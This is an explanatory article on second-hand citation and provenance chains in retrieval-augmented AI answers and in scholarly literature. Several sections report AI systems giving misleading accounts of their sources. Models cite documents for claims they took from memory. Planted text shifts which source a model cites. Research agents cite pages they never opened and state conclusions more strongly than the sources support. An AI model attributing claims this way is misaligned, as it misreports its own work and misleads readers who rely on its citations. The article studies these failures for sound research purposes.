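# Second-hand citation and provenance chains in retrieval-augmented AI answers

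## What is a second-hand citation in a model's answer?

A second-hand citation leaves out part of the chain of sources through which information reached a model's answer. Such citations can occur in retrieval-augmented generation, where a program searches a collection of documents and gives what it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from that material. Researchers first proposed the technique in 2020, and AI systems now commonly use it to answer from the web. A language model working alone answers from its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, which hold nothing newer than the training data and no usable record of where a fact came from. Retrieval supplies newer or private material, and the answer includes citations that link sentences to documents so that readers can check them. But much of what a search finds is retold from earlier sources, as when an encyclopedia article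 repeats a biography or a news story repeats a press release.

### From question to citation

Google explains the steps in its developer documentation with the example of who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. The model first determines whether a search would help. If so, it runs a query, here "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", and writes an answer from the results. Annotations link each cited span of text, such as characters 0 to 56, to a web address. In the example, the sentence about Spain beating England 2–1 links to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, about Spain's record fourth title, links to UEFA, which runs the tournament.

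The software pastes the retrieved passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, in a step the user never sees. The template in *VeriCite* (2025), a method for making citations more reliable, is typical. It opens with an instruction to cite at least one passage in every sentence, then gives the question and a list of passages, each with a number and a title. A bracketed number in the answer refers to a place on that list. The model produces this number the same way it produces the words around it, and nothing in this arrangement ensures that the number matches the passage the sentence came from.

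*Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for web search with its Claude models, includes an example that helps define the terms. A user asks when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born. The search returns his Wikipedia article, and the model answers, citing it, that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan.

A *claim* is one statement in an answer that can be true or false (here there are two, a date and a place). The *credited source* is the source that the citation names, here Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors took the date from a published work, whose author presumably got it from another source, and someone first recorded it from direct knowledge. The *origin* is the source that first made the claim from its own observation, data or reasoning. Wikipedia is an *intermediary*, a document or program that passes on a claim it did not originate. A *hop*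 is a step at which the claim passes from one holder to the next, and the *provenance chain* is the ordered series of sources and processing steps from origin to answer.

"Origin" and "intermediary" describe a source's role in a single claim, so the same page can be the origin of one claim and an intermediary for the next. UEFA is probably the origin of a list of its own champions. The Al Jazeera match report is an origin if its reporter watched the final and an intermediary if an editor rewrote a news agency's copy, but the citation looks the same either way.

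### Support and supply

A source *supports* a claim if a reader could conclude the claim from what the source contains. A source *supplies* a claim if the system took the claim from it, whether or not another source also supports it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance", meaning a promise that the cited source supplied the claim, but most readers can only check whether the source supports it.

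Support can also be partial, as in the Shannon example. Along with the address, Anthropic's tool returns up to 150 characters of the cited text. Here, that excerpt includes Shannon's dates but ends before any mention of Petoskey. The full article may well settle the birthplace, but a reader who looks only at the excerpt can confirm only half of the sentence.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, the answer is that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and there are two retrieved documents, one that states this and one that praises Berlin's night-life. If the model learned the answer in training and then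 attached the document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document, so comparing the answer with the document cannot show which happened.

Khan and Bhuyan showed that a model can change which source it cites without changing its answer. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, their baseline model answered Heath Ledger and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, left the Ledger article in place, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. The planted words moved the citation in this way for between 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets built from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set built from web pages.

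Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models' claims came from the retrieved passages. They replaced a value such as a date with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value must have had it from memory. Across six open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, and the four larger models still attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of these claims from memory. The rate depends on which false value the experimenters chose: for one mid-sized model, it was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The experiment is good evidence that this failure exists, but all six models are small by 2026 standards, so the results are a poor guide to how often it occurs in commercial systems.

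### Skipping the intermediary, or stopping at it

Suppose a hospital runs a trial and finds that a drug cuts relapses by a third, a newspaper reports the finding, and an AI system retrieves only the newspaper article. An answer that credits the trial, as reported in the newspaper, gives as much of the chain as the system can establish. An answer gives less of the chain if it skips the intermediary by citing only the trial, which the system never retrieved, or stops at the intermediary by citing only the newspaper, as if the finding were the newspaper's own.

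When a system takes a claim about a hospital's trial from a newspaper but cites only the trial, the reader cannot see that the answer relies on the newspaper's account. The citation looks like better scholarship because it points to the primary source. If the trial found the effect in only one subgroup and the newspaper left that out, the error is attributed to the hospital, and the reader has no reason to check the newspaper. Even when the trial supports the claim, the citation implies that the system checked the trial when it did not.

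When a model cites only an intermediary, such as a newspaper article about a trial, the link works and the passage supports the model's sentence. But the reader lacks most of the information needed to weigh the finding, such as who ran the trial and how many patients took part. The reader also cannot tell whether a second newspaper with the same figure is further evidence or another copy of the same report.

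*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) lists three functions of citation in scholarly work: verification, credit, and provenance, which means tracing where information came from. If a model cites the hospital and skips the newspaper, it credits the hospital but misstates provenance, and a reader who wants to verify the claim may not find it in the cited document. If the model cites only the newspaper, the reader can verify that the newspaper printed the figure, but the hospital gets no credit. Under the definition in Wallat and colleagues, only the first citation is unfaithful, because the credited source is not among the retrieved documents. The citation to the newspaper counts as faithful because the system retrieved the newspaper, which both supports and supplied the sentence, but the reader still does not learn whose finding it is.

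### The Damasio note

Ouilhet Olmos (2026), in *The Interface Is Downstream*, describes an answer that cited sources without citing the intermediary it took them from. Since January 2026 he has built and used a personal agent called Alicia, a language model with tools that searches an archive of his notes and its own earlier writing. In one test, Alicia produced an answer in Spanish that cited notes on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and the music producer Rick Rubin. Both notes were in the archive, but the search had returned neither. It had returned one of Alicia's own syntheses, *Courage and vulnerability are the same gesture*, which described ideas from Damasio and Rubin and put a link to a source beside each idea. Alicia translated the ideas and kept two of the links, but did not cite the synthesis.

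Ouilhet Olmos prints the wording at each stage, so a reader can trace the Damasio claim back from the answer. In the answer, courage requires vulnerability because one has to feel the fear signal in the body and not suppress it. In the synthesis, true courage is the integration of the fear signal, an idea credited to Damasio's neuroscience. The credited note, filed under Damasio's book *Feeling & Knowing*, has the book's bibliographic details and a broad sentence connecting feeling with self-knowledge and relationships, but nothing about courage. The meaning also changed between the synthesis and the answer, since integrating a signal is not quite the same as feeling it in the body.

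Alicia also wrote that broad sentence in the note, so a reader who sees Damasio's name in the answer is reading several layers of text by one program. As far as the trace shows, the interpretation originated in the synthesis, although the synthesis attributes it to Damasio. The trace doesn't show whether the book contains the idea.

A data scientist then reviewed all 33 bracketed citations from the tests, without knowing which model had written which. A citation counted as direct if the search had returned the credited note. It counted as relayed if the search had not returned that note but had returned an intermediary that credited it and supplied at least part of the claim. Twenty citations were relayed, twelve direct and one unclear, because of a shortened title. In sixteen of the relayed cases the intermediary had supplied the whole claim. The reviewer also judged how far an excerpt from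 the credited source supported each claim:

| Path | Citations | Full support | Partial support | No support | Not inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed | 20 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Direct | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The excerpt fully supported the claim for 2 of the 15 relayed citations inspected, compared with 6 of the 12 citations whose credited source was retrieved. The share with no support was about the same in both groups (6 of 15 and 5 of 12), so retrieving the credited source did not guarantee that the excerpt supported the claim.

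An automated audit of the same tests counted zero citations in the best-attributed answer because it looked only for brackets. That answer, in Spanish, opened with "Según la síntesis del vault" (according to the synthesis in the archive) and then named the sources that the synthesis credited, so it stated the chain in prose. A score based on the audit's count would rank an answer that omitted its intermediary above one that named it. Ouilhet Olmos has since made the audit treat prose attributions separately, and he proposes a record format for such chains.

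These citations don't give a rate for AI systems in general, because they come from repeated runs of three prompts on one agent. One reviewer judged them, nobody has settled the doubtful judgment, and the archive is private, so no outsider can repeat the count. Alicia's archive also contains a lot of Alicia's own writing, which probably makes retrieving an intermediary more likely than it would be elsewhere. The Damasio trace doesn't depend on the count, because the three texts are available to compare. In a matched comparison, the failure appeared both in a model that Ouilhet Olmos had given extra training on the archive and in the original, so the extra training is an unlikely cause.

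### Hops outside and inside the system

In the newspaper example, the hop happened outside the system, when one publication took a claim from another before any search began. Alicia's synthesis is harder to classify because it was the system's own output, stored and later retrieved as a document. Other hops happen entirely inside the system while it prepares a single answer, and readers are even less likely to notice them.

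A model that cites a web page may be writing from an excerpt that a program cut out of the page. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its web search tool returns results as a title, an address and a snippet of content. OpenAI lists searching, opening a page and searching within a page as separate actions. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write code that filters the search results before they reach the text the model works from. Developers who use OpenAI's tool can request every address the model consulted, often a longer list than the citations in the answer, but the list does not show which excerpt supplied which sentence.

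Systems that write long research reports add more hops. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2025 Anthropic article that describes sub-agents running their own searches and condensing their findings for a lead agent. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which reader agents pass on snippets of evidence tagged with their sources, and a separate writer agent produces the report and its bibliography. In these systems, one agent reads the document and another writes the sentence, and everything between them is an intermediary.

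Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared this to a game of telephone and measured the mistakes at each step. They ran twenty research tasks on three open-source systems and had a language model check samples of each agent's output against its input for invented statements and missing or incomplete citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q, snippets taken from a single document had mistakes 3.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% for summaries that merged all the documents found for a query and 70.8% for the notes a researcher agent wrote from those summaries. These percentages are approximate, because the automated check agreed exactly with human annotators on only 76% of sentences, but checking errors are unlikely to explain the large gap between 3.8% and 62.0%. In MS-Agent, another of the systems, the final report sometimes cited the identifiers of an agent's notes,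 an intermediary that exists only inside the system, instead of the source documents.

Mistakes from early hops sometimes reach the reader. In one chain that Hirsch and colleagues followed, a searcher agent made up a claim and the later agents passed it on faithfully. Yet for AI-Q they attribute 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. That figure may overstate the last hop's share, because they traced each error backwards from the finished report and stopped at the first agent they found at fault, without counting any earlier mistake behind it. They also removed a hop by giving the orchestrator single-document snippets instead of the researcher's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, a modest gain given standard errors of about four points on each figure.

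## Have AI research systems read the sources they cite?

AI research systems usually have not opened the sources they cite. For *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett gave seven systems 125 research questions and checked the logs to see which cited pages each system had opened. The OpenAI models opened at most 30% of the links they cited, and the Anthropic models opened less than 4%.

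A system can take a claim from an excerpt in the search results without ever opening the page. The logs are fairly direct evidence of this, but they can't show whether the cited page is itself an intermediary, such as an encyclopedia or a reprint. Finding that out requires examining the cited pages, and the evidence about those is patchier.

### Opened and unopened pages

Depending on the set of questions, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 9% to 19% of the links it cited and GPT Sol 5.6 opened 16% to 30%; Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1.1% to 3.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 opened 0.2% to 2.3%. On the largest set, 65 questions about AI research, Luna wrote 45 reports without opening any page it cited, and Sonnet 5 wrote 44 such reports.

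A model may read some of a page's text in search results without opening the page. Luna's logs show what the model received from a search, typically a snippet of about 585 characters, or roughly a hundred words. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had received two sentences or most of the article. Their figures for Claude count only the times it fetched a full page, so the gap between Luna's 19% and Sonnet 5's 2% does not reliably show which model read more. The Luna figure is the better evidence that a research system writes mainly from excerpts.

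Even when a system opens a page, the model writing the report may not read it. QUEST, an open research agent, visited between 29% and 74% of the pages it cited, far more than any other system. But its visit tool passes each page to a second model, GPT-5-mini, which returns selected evidence and a short summary suited to QUEST's stated goal. The model that writes the report never sees the page itself, and its citation doesn't mention GPT-5-mini.

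### Conclusions stronger than the sources

A system that works from excerpts will tend to miss qualifications further down the page. The likely result is what Singha Roy and colleagues call *smoothing*, a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than they together justify. Their measure, SmoothScore, uses language models to detect it.

First, a model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any hedges attached to them. Two further passes then go through the full text of every document the report cites. One collects evidence for each conclusion, and the other collects whatever a skeptic would raise against it. The software next groups the evidence by the part of the conclusion it bears on. Finally, GPT-5 scores how much the conclusion would have to change to be faithful to the evidence. A score of 1 means no change,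 2 means adding a caveat, 3 means changing the scope or confidence, 4 means making the conclusion much narrower or openly mixed, and 5 means dropping it.

In one example, Luna was asked about two ways of training models on images as well as text. It concluded that turning images into word-like tokens looked more promising than building around Stable Diffusion, an image generator. One paper it cited, on a token-based model called Emu3, reports that people preferred Emu3's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model. A table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than that model on an automated benchmark. The judge put both findings under one aspect, weighed them with the rest of the evidence, and gave the conclusion a 4.

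The table gives each system's range across the four question sets. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

| System | Cited links opened | Mean SmoothScore | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 8.9–19.2% | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 16.1–30.0% | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2–2.3% | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% |
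| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1–3.5% | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 0–0.5% | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% |
| QUEST (open model) | 29.4–73.8% | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | not visible | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions themselves without knowing which system had written each one. GPT-5 gave exactly the same score as the first researcher 56% of the time, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other (58%). But of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored at 3 or more, the first researcher scored only 62% that high, which suggests that the percentages in the last column are too high. An OpenAI judge might also favor OpenAI's models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored more harshly, both ranked Luna best, DR Tulu second and Gemini last, as the human scorer did. That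 check didn't include the Claude systems, so their place in the middle is based only on GPT-5's scores.

### Does reading the documents help?

QUEST opened the most pages of any system in the table but still overstated more than half of its conclusions. This would be expected if its extracts leave out the inconvenient parts of those pages, but the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

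So Singha Roy and colleagues ran an experiment on 61 of the questions. They turned off web search and gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents that their own earlier reports had cited. In some runs they also added instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements, and avoid merging separate findings into a stronger one. These are the shares of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

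| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Sonnet 5 still overstated half of its conclusions when its prompt included every cited document. Access to the text is therefore not enough to prevent overstatement, and SmoothScore can't be used to measure unread sources. The large drop came only when the models had both the documents and the instructions. Some of that drop may come from the models tailoring their answers to the judge, since the instructions name much the same faults that it marks down. But the instructions did little for Luna until it had the documents, which is hard to explain if the snippets already contained the missing qualifications.

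One corrected conclusion was about how a model can keep learning without losing old skills. The web-search version stated that protection for important parameters should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although the papers it cited included evidence that freezing works. The version written with the documents and the instructions listed frozen components among the workable methods.

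In a second experiment, Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their finished reports without web access, and GPT-5 graded the results against a benchmark's expert-written checklists instead of using SmoothScore. Luna's score rose by 0.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 1.1 when they revised with no new material, compared with 4.1 and 9.7 when they had the full cited documents. The documents evidently contained material that the experts wanted and the first drafts had left out. The reports revised with the documents were also more than twice as long as the drafts, which gave them more chances to match a checklist. However, the reports revised without documents had grown by half, and their scores barely rose.

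### AI-written pages

A separate question is what kind of pages the systems cite, and the largest recent audit of this looked for pages written by AI. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these, and Pangram, a commercial detector, classed about 16% of those as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

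The true share of pages with AI text is probably higher, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. It made no mistakes on the 200 human texts and 200 machine texts that the researchers assembled. Allaham and Diakopoulos also checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found no disclosure of AI use on any of them, so readers would have had little chance of noticing.

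This audit only suggests second-hand citation. A program that writes an article about sea levels has measured nothing, so the article can only be an intermediary. But some flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers. The scientists may have run a trial and used AI to polish the prose, in which case the paper is still the origin of its findings. The clearest intermediary on the list is factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". The citations included 28 flagged pages from that site, and in those cases one AI system was citing another's answer.

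### Encyclopedias and other go-betweens

Wikipedia, which takes nearly all its facts from other sources, was the most cited site in the audit. It received 15.2% of the citations to the top 25 sites, which together received 23.8% of all citations, so its share of the total was about 3.6%. This is a direct measure of citations to a known intermediary, but Allaham and Diakopoulos did not record whether any of the answers also named Wikipedia's own references.

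Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI, adds another step to the chain. It draws on Wikipedia and cites it at the end of many articles, as Fortune (2025) reported when it launched. An assistant that cites Grokipedia may therefore be passing on an AI system's version of a Wikipedia editor's version of a published source. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still credits it with finding obscure facts, and assistants seem to have used it for obscure topics. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, tests by the Guardian found GPT-5.2 citing it on the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and on the historian Richard Evans. The Verge, as quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, found such citations in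 Google's and Microsoft's AI products and in Perplexity, and heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* also lists Claude.

These are real cases of second-hand citation, but they are rare compared with citations of Wikipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the marketing-data firm Ahrefs counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, or about 1 to 70.

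AI answers sometimes omit who runs the sites they cite. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site styled as a local newspaper, and that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Some of these sites may do their own reporting, so the figure doesn't measure second-hand citation, but it does show how little a reader can learn about the provenance chain from a site's name.

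Counts like this go out of date quickly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports data showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. The firm that collected the data warned that a fault in its collection might explain part of the drop.

### Copies of news articles

Researchers can test AI citations directly by starting from news articles whose original publisher is known. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism did this in early 2025 and described the test in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL. They used only excerpts for which Google listed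 the original article in its first three results. The tools still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

Only a minority of those errors were second-hand citations, in which a tool found the right article but linked to a copy. Many answers named the wrong article, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions (copies that another site carries by agreement) of three of the ten Texas Tribune articles, and the free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy of one. Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune at the time. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocked its crawler, the program that collects pages. Search Engine Journal describes two similar links from an earlier Tow Center test of ChatGPT, in 2024. One led to an unauthorized copy of a New York Times article, and the other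 to a syndicated copy of an MIT Technology Review article, although MIT Technology Review allowed OpenAI's crawlers.

These cases are the most direct observations of a system citing an intermediary instead of the original source, but the Tow Center does not report how often they occurred overall. It also ran each query only once, on products that have since changed a great deal.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, has a rate, but for a much broader category of problem. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of the broadcasters, gives the main results in its own *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Of more than 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 31% had serious problems with sourcing. Gemini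 was worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The 31% combines missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, including answers that give no source or credit the wrong broadcaster, so answers that skipped or didn't name an intermediary could make up anywhere from almost none to most of it. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that it was still quoting the 2025 figures in July.

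## How do claims change as they are copied from source to source?

When people copy a claim, they may leave out its conditions, present a guess as a finding, or credit a source that never made the claim. Researchers have measured these changes best in scholarly papers, where they can compare each citing sentence with the source it names.

### Repeated misprints

In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in citations to estimate how many scientists read the papers they cite. Two authors will seldom mistype a page number in the same way by chance, so when the same wrong number appears repeatedly, most of the authors who used it must have copied it.

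"Read Before You Cite!" (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) uses misprints in citations to estimate how many people read the papers they cite. Its main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. If each different misprint was made once and then copied, 151 of the 196 citations were copied. If the people who wrote the other 45 all read the paper, the share of readers is 45/196, or 23%.

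That count can err in both directions. Some of the 45 may have made a new misprint while copying. Authors with misprints are also not typical, since a copier can inherit an error as well as make one. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore modeled the whole process. Each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper, then goes to the original with probability R or copies the reference as it stands. Either way, there is a small chance of a new misprint. With N citations, T misprinted citations and D distinct misprints, the model gives:

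R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

The formula gives 22% for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper. It assumes that the proportion of misprinted citations has stopped changing, and without that assumption the result falls to 17%. The headline estimate is therefore about 20%.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate of how many citers had read the paper they cited may be too low, because some repeated misprints may be coincidences. They put the chance of repeating a misprint by accident at 1 in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit, but there are only 36 ways to get one digit wrong (nine wrong digits in each of four places). Coincidence still can't explain a misprint that appeared 78 times.

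The bigger problem is that misprints measure copying, and an author can read a paper closely and still copy its reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original. They added that a reader who tracked the paper down through a misprinted reference would probably have noticed the mistake. Both points are plausible, but they offered no data for either. They also stretched the word "reader" to include anyone who took the reference from a trusted source, such as a well-used database. Under that definition, the 20% estimates where authors got their references. Their later *An introduction to the theory of citing* is more careful and describes repeated misprints as "most likely" the result of copying from another paper's reference list.

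Earlier tests also found copying, at very different rates. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes a study by Broadus of 148 papers that cited both a famous book and a paper whose title the book had misquoted. About 23% repeated the book's mistake. This probably undercounts copying, because some authors could have copied a correct reference from a third paper. In another test, by Hoerman and Nowicke, six of seven papers repeated a mistake, but that sample is too small to settle anything.

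### A belief about a muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed a claim through the literature to see what happened to its content. Many specialists believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibers. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed this belief, with 675 citations about it. He compared what the citing sentences stated with what the cited papers had reported.

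Of the ten papers that reported the experiments at issue, four supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supporting ones, so hostility to rival laboratories doesn't explain the bias. Three more of the six came from independent laboratories that had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28 of them.

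His second distortion, *amplification*, is the spread of a belief through citations to papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. He counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next, and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The growth in paths is less dramatic than it sounds, because one new citation of a review opens a path to everything the review cites. Still, it illustrates how a newcomer could find the claim in many papers without finding any new evidence for it.

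*Invention* covers several ways of creating a fact by citing. In one, which Greenberg calls citation transmutation, a hypothesis becomes a finding. A paper had suggested that certain amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as stating outright that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for this idea about timing, nine were to papers that didn't address it. In another form, citation diversion, an author cites a real result but changes its meaning. One study had found no β amyloid or its precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three papers cited it as confirming the belief, and over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

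Greenberg tested what the bias contributed by simulating a version of the network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. An algorithm of the kind that search engines use to find authoritative pages ranked five of the six neglected papers as authorities in the simulated network, but none of them in the real one. He did no experiments on whether the belief was true, and a single case can't show how common these distortions are.

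### The letter about hospital patients

Omitting one condition can change a claim as much as inventing a result. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had studied 39,946 hospital inpatients, as Becker notes in a *BMJ* editorial. Of these, 11,822 took a narcotic painkiller at least once, according to California Healthline's *How One Letter To The Editor Helped Shape The Course*. Their conclusion had two conditions: addiction was rare among patients who received narcotics in hospital and had not been addicted before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *how a 101 word letter in an academic journal*.

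Leung and colleagues (2017) reviewed the 608 citations the letter had received by the end of March 2017. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports their finding that 72% cited the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. CBS News quotes one author who wrote that a group of pain patients "is literally at no risk for addiction".

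The hospital condition mattered because doctors later prescribed opioids to people living at home with chronic pain from conditions such as bad backs and severe arthritis, and the letter contained no evidence about those patients. Its evidence was thin even for inpatients. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that, with the hospital databases of 1980, cases of addiction could have come to light after patients went home.

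These counts show how often authors left out the condition, but not where in the chain of citations it was lost. An author who omitted the hospital setting may have copied the claim from an earlier paper, or may have read all five sentences of the letter and simplified them. The letter's effect on medicine is even harder to measure. Juurlink calls it "the key bit of literature" that helped manufacturers reassure doctors, and its citations more than doubled after OxyContin reached the market in the mid-1990s. But more papers about opioids would produce more citations of the letter whether or not it changed anyone's prescribing.

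### How often do papers misreport their sources?

The opioid letter is a famous case, so it is a poor guide to ordinary practice. Researchers have checked ordinary papers for *quotation errors*, where the cited source does not support the sentence that cites it. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled earlier studies of these errors in medicine. Their 2025 meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, found that the errors remain common, with no evidence of improvement in recent years.

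Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, put the rate of citation errors at 17% in a speech quoted by the information scientist Jodi Schneider, but he credited the figure only to "a recent study". *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* (Liu, Xu and Huang, 2026) gives 20% to 25% for biomedical papers, also from earlier work, so both figures are second-hand. Estimates differ partly because errors counted per quotation come out lower than errors counted per reference checked. Thorp thought that many of the errors had little consequence.

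Authors sometimes copy citation errors from earlier papers. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in five inaccurate citations of much-cited biomedical papers is connected to an earlier chain of inaccurate ones. They looked for the hidden step in such chains, where an author learns about an original paper from an intermediary and cites only the original. They took 2,948 papers on antibody-drug conjugates, a type of cancer drug, and compared later papers that cited the same original. They counted a pair as suspicious if the two citing sentences were close in meaning, the reference lists shared at least ten works, and neither paper cited the other.

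They flagged 6,165 of about 2.1 million comparisons. In one pair, both papers stated that researchers had proposed fluorescence tests or digital image analysis to identify a type of breast cancer. The later sentence used "methods" and "such as" where the earlier one used "assays" and "including".

Similar wording in two sentences about the same paper can look like paraphrase, but two specialists summarizing that paper can easily write nearly the same sentence. Three experts all judged a citation relationship possible in 85 of 100 flagged pairs, but they saw only the sentences, and the sample included no unflagged pairs for comparison. The flagged pairs are best treated as leads to check. The 6,165 flagged pairs make up 0.3% of 2.1 million sentence pairs, most of which nobody would suspect, so this percentage is not the share of citations with a hidden intermediary.

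### False references that look confirmed

Language models can start a citation chain that has no origin by producing a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for such references among 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 citations whose titles had no close match, and sixteen assistants checked them by hand. They confirmed invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The yearly share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but Xu and colleagues could not tell which references a model had written.

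The error Xu and colleagues found most often was a wrong title for a real paper. Sixteen papers cited *AugMix: A Simple Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty under Data Shift*, and Google Scholar counted 220 citations under that title. The correct title is *AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty*. Xu and colleagues found the wrong title in the citation given by the cite button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews, and think the button may be the source of the error.

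If so, AugMix is a counterexample to the misprint argument. By Simkin and Roychowdhury's first estimate, one distinct error in sixteen references would imply that at most one author in sixteen had read the paper, yet all sixteen could have had it open when they clicked the button. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of the researchers who answered said they mostly get references from Google Scholar's cite button, and only 4.8% said they copy them from other papers. A repeated error is therefore weaker evidence of copying between papers than it was in 2003. Such copying still happens, though, and Xu and colleagues followed one error from a published paper into later ones. In the same survey, 13 of the 75 AI users said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them.

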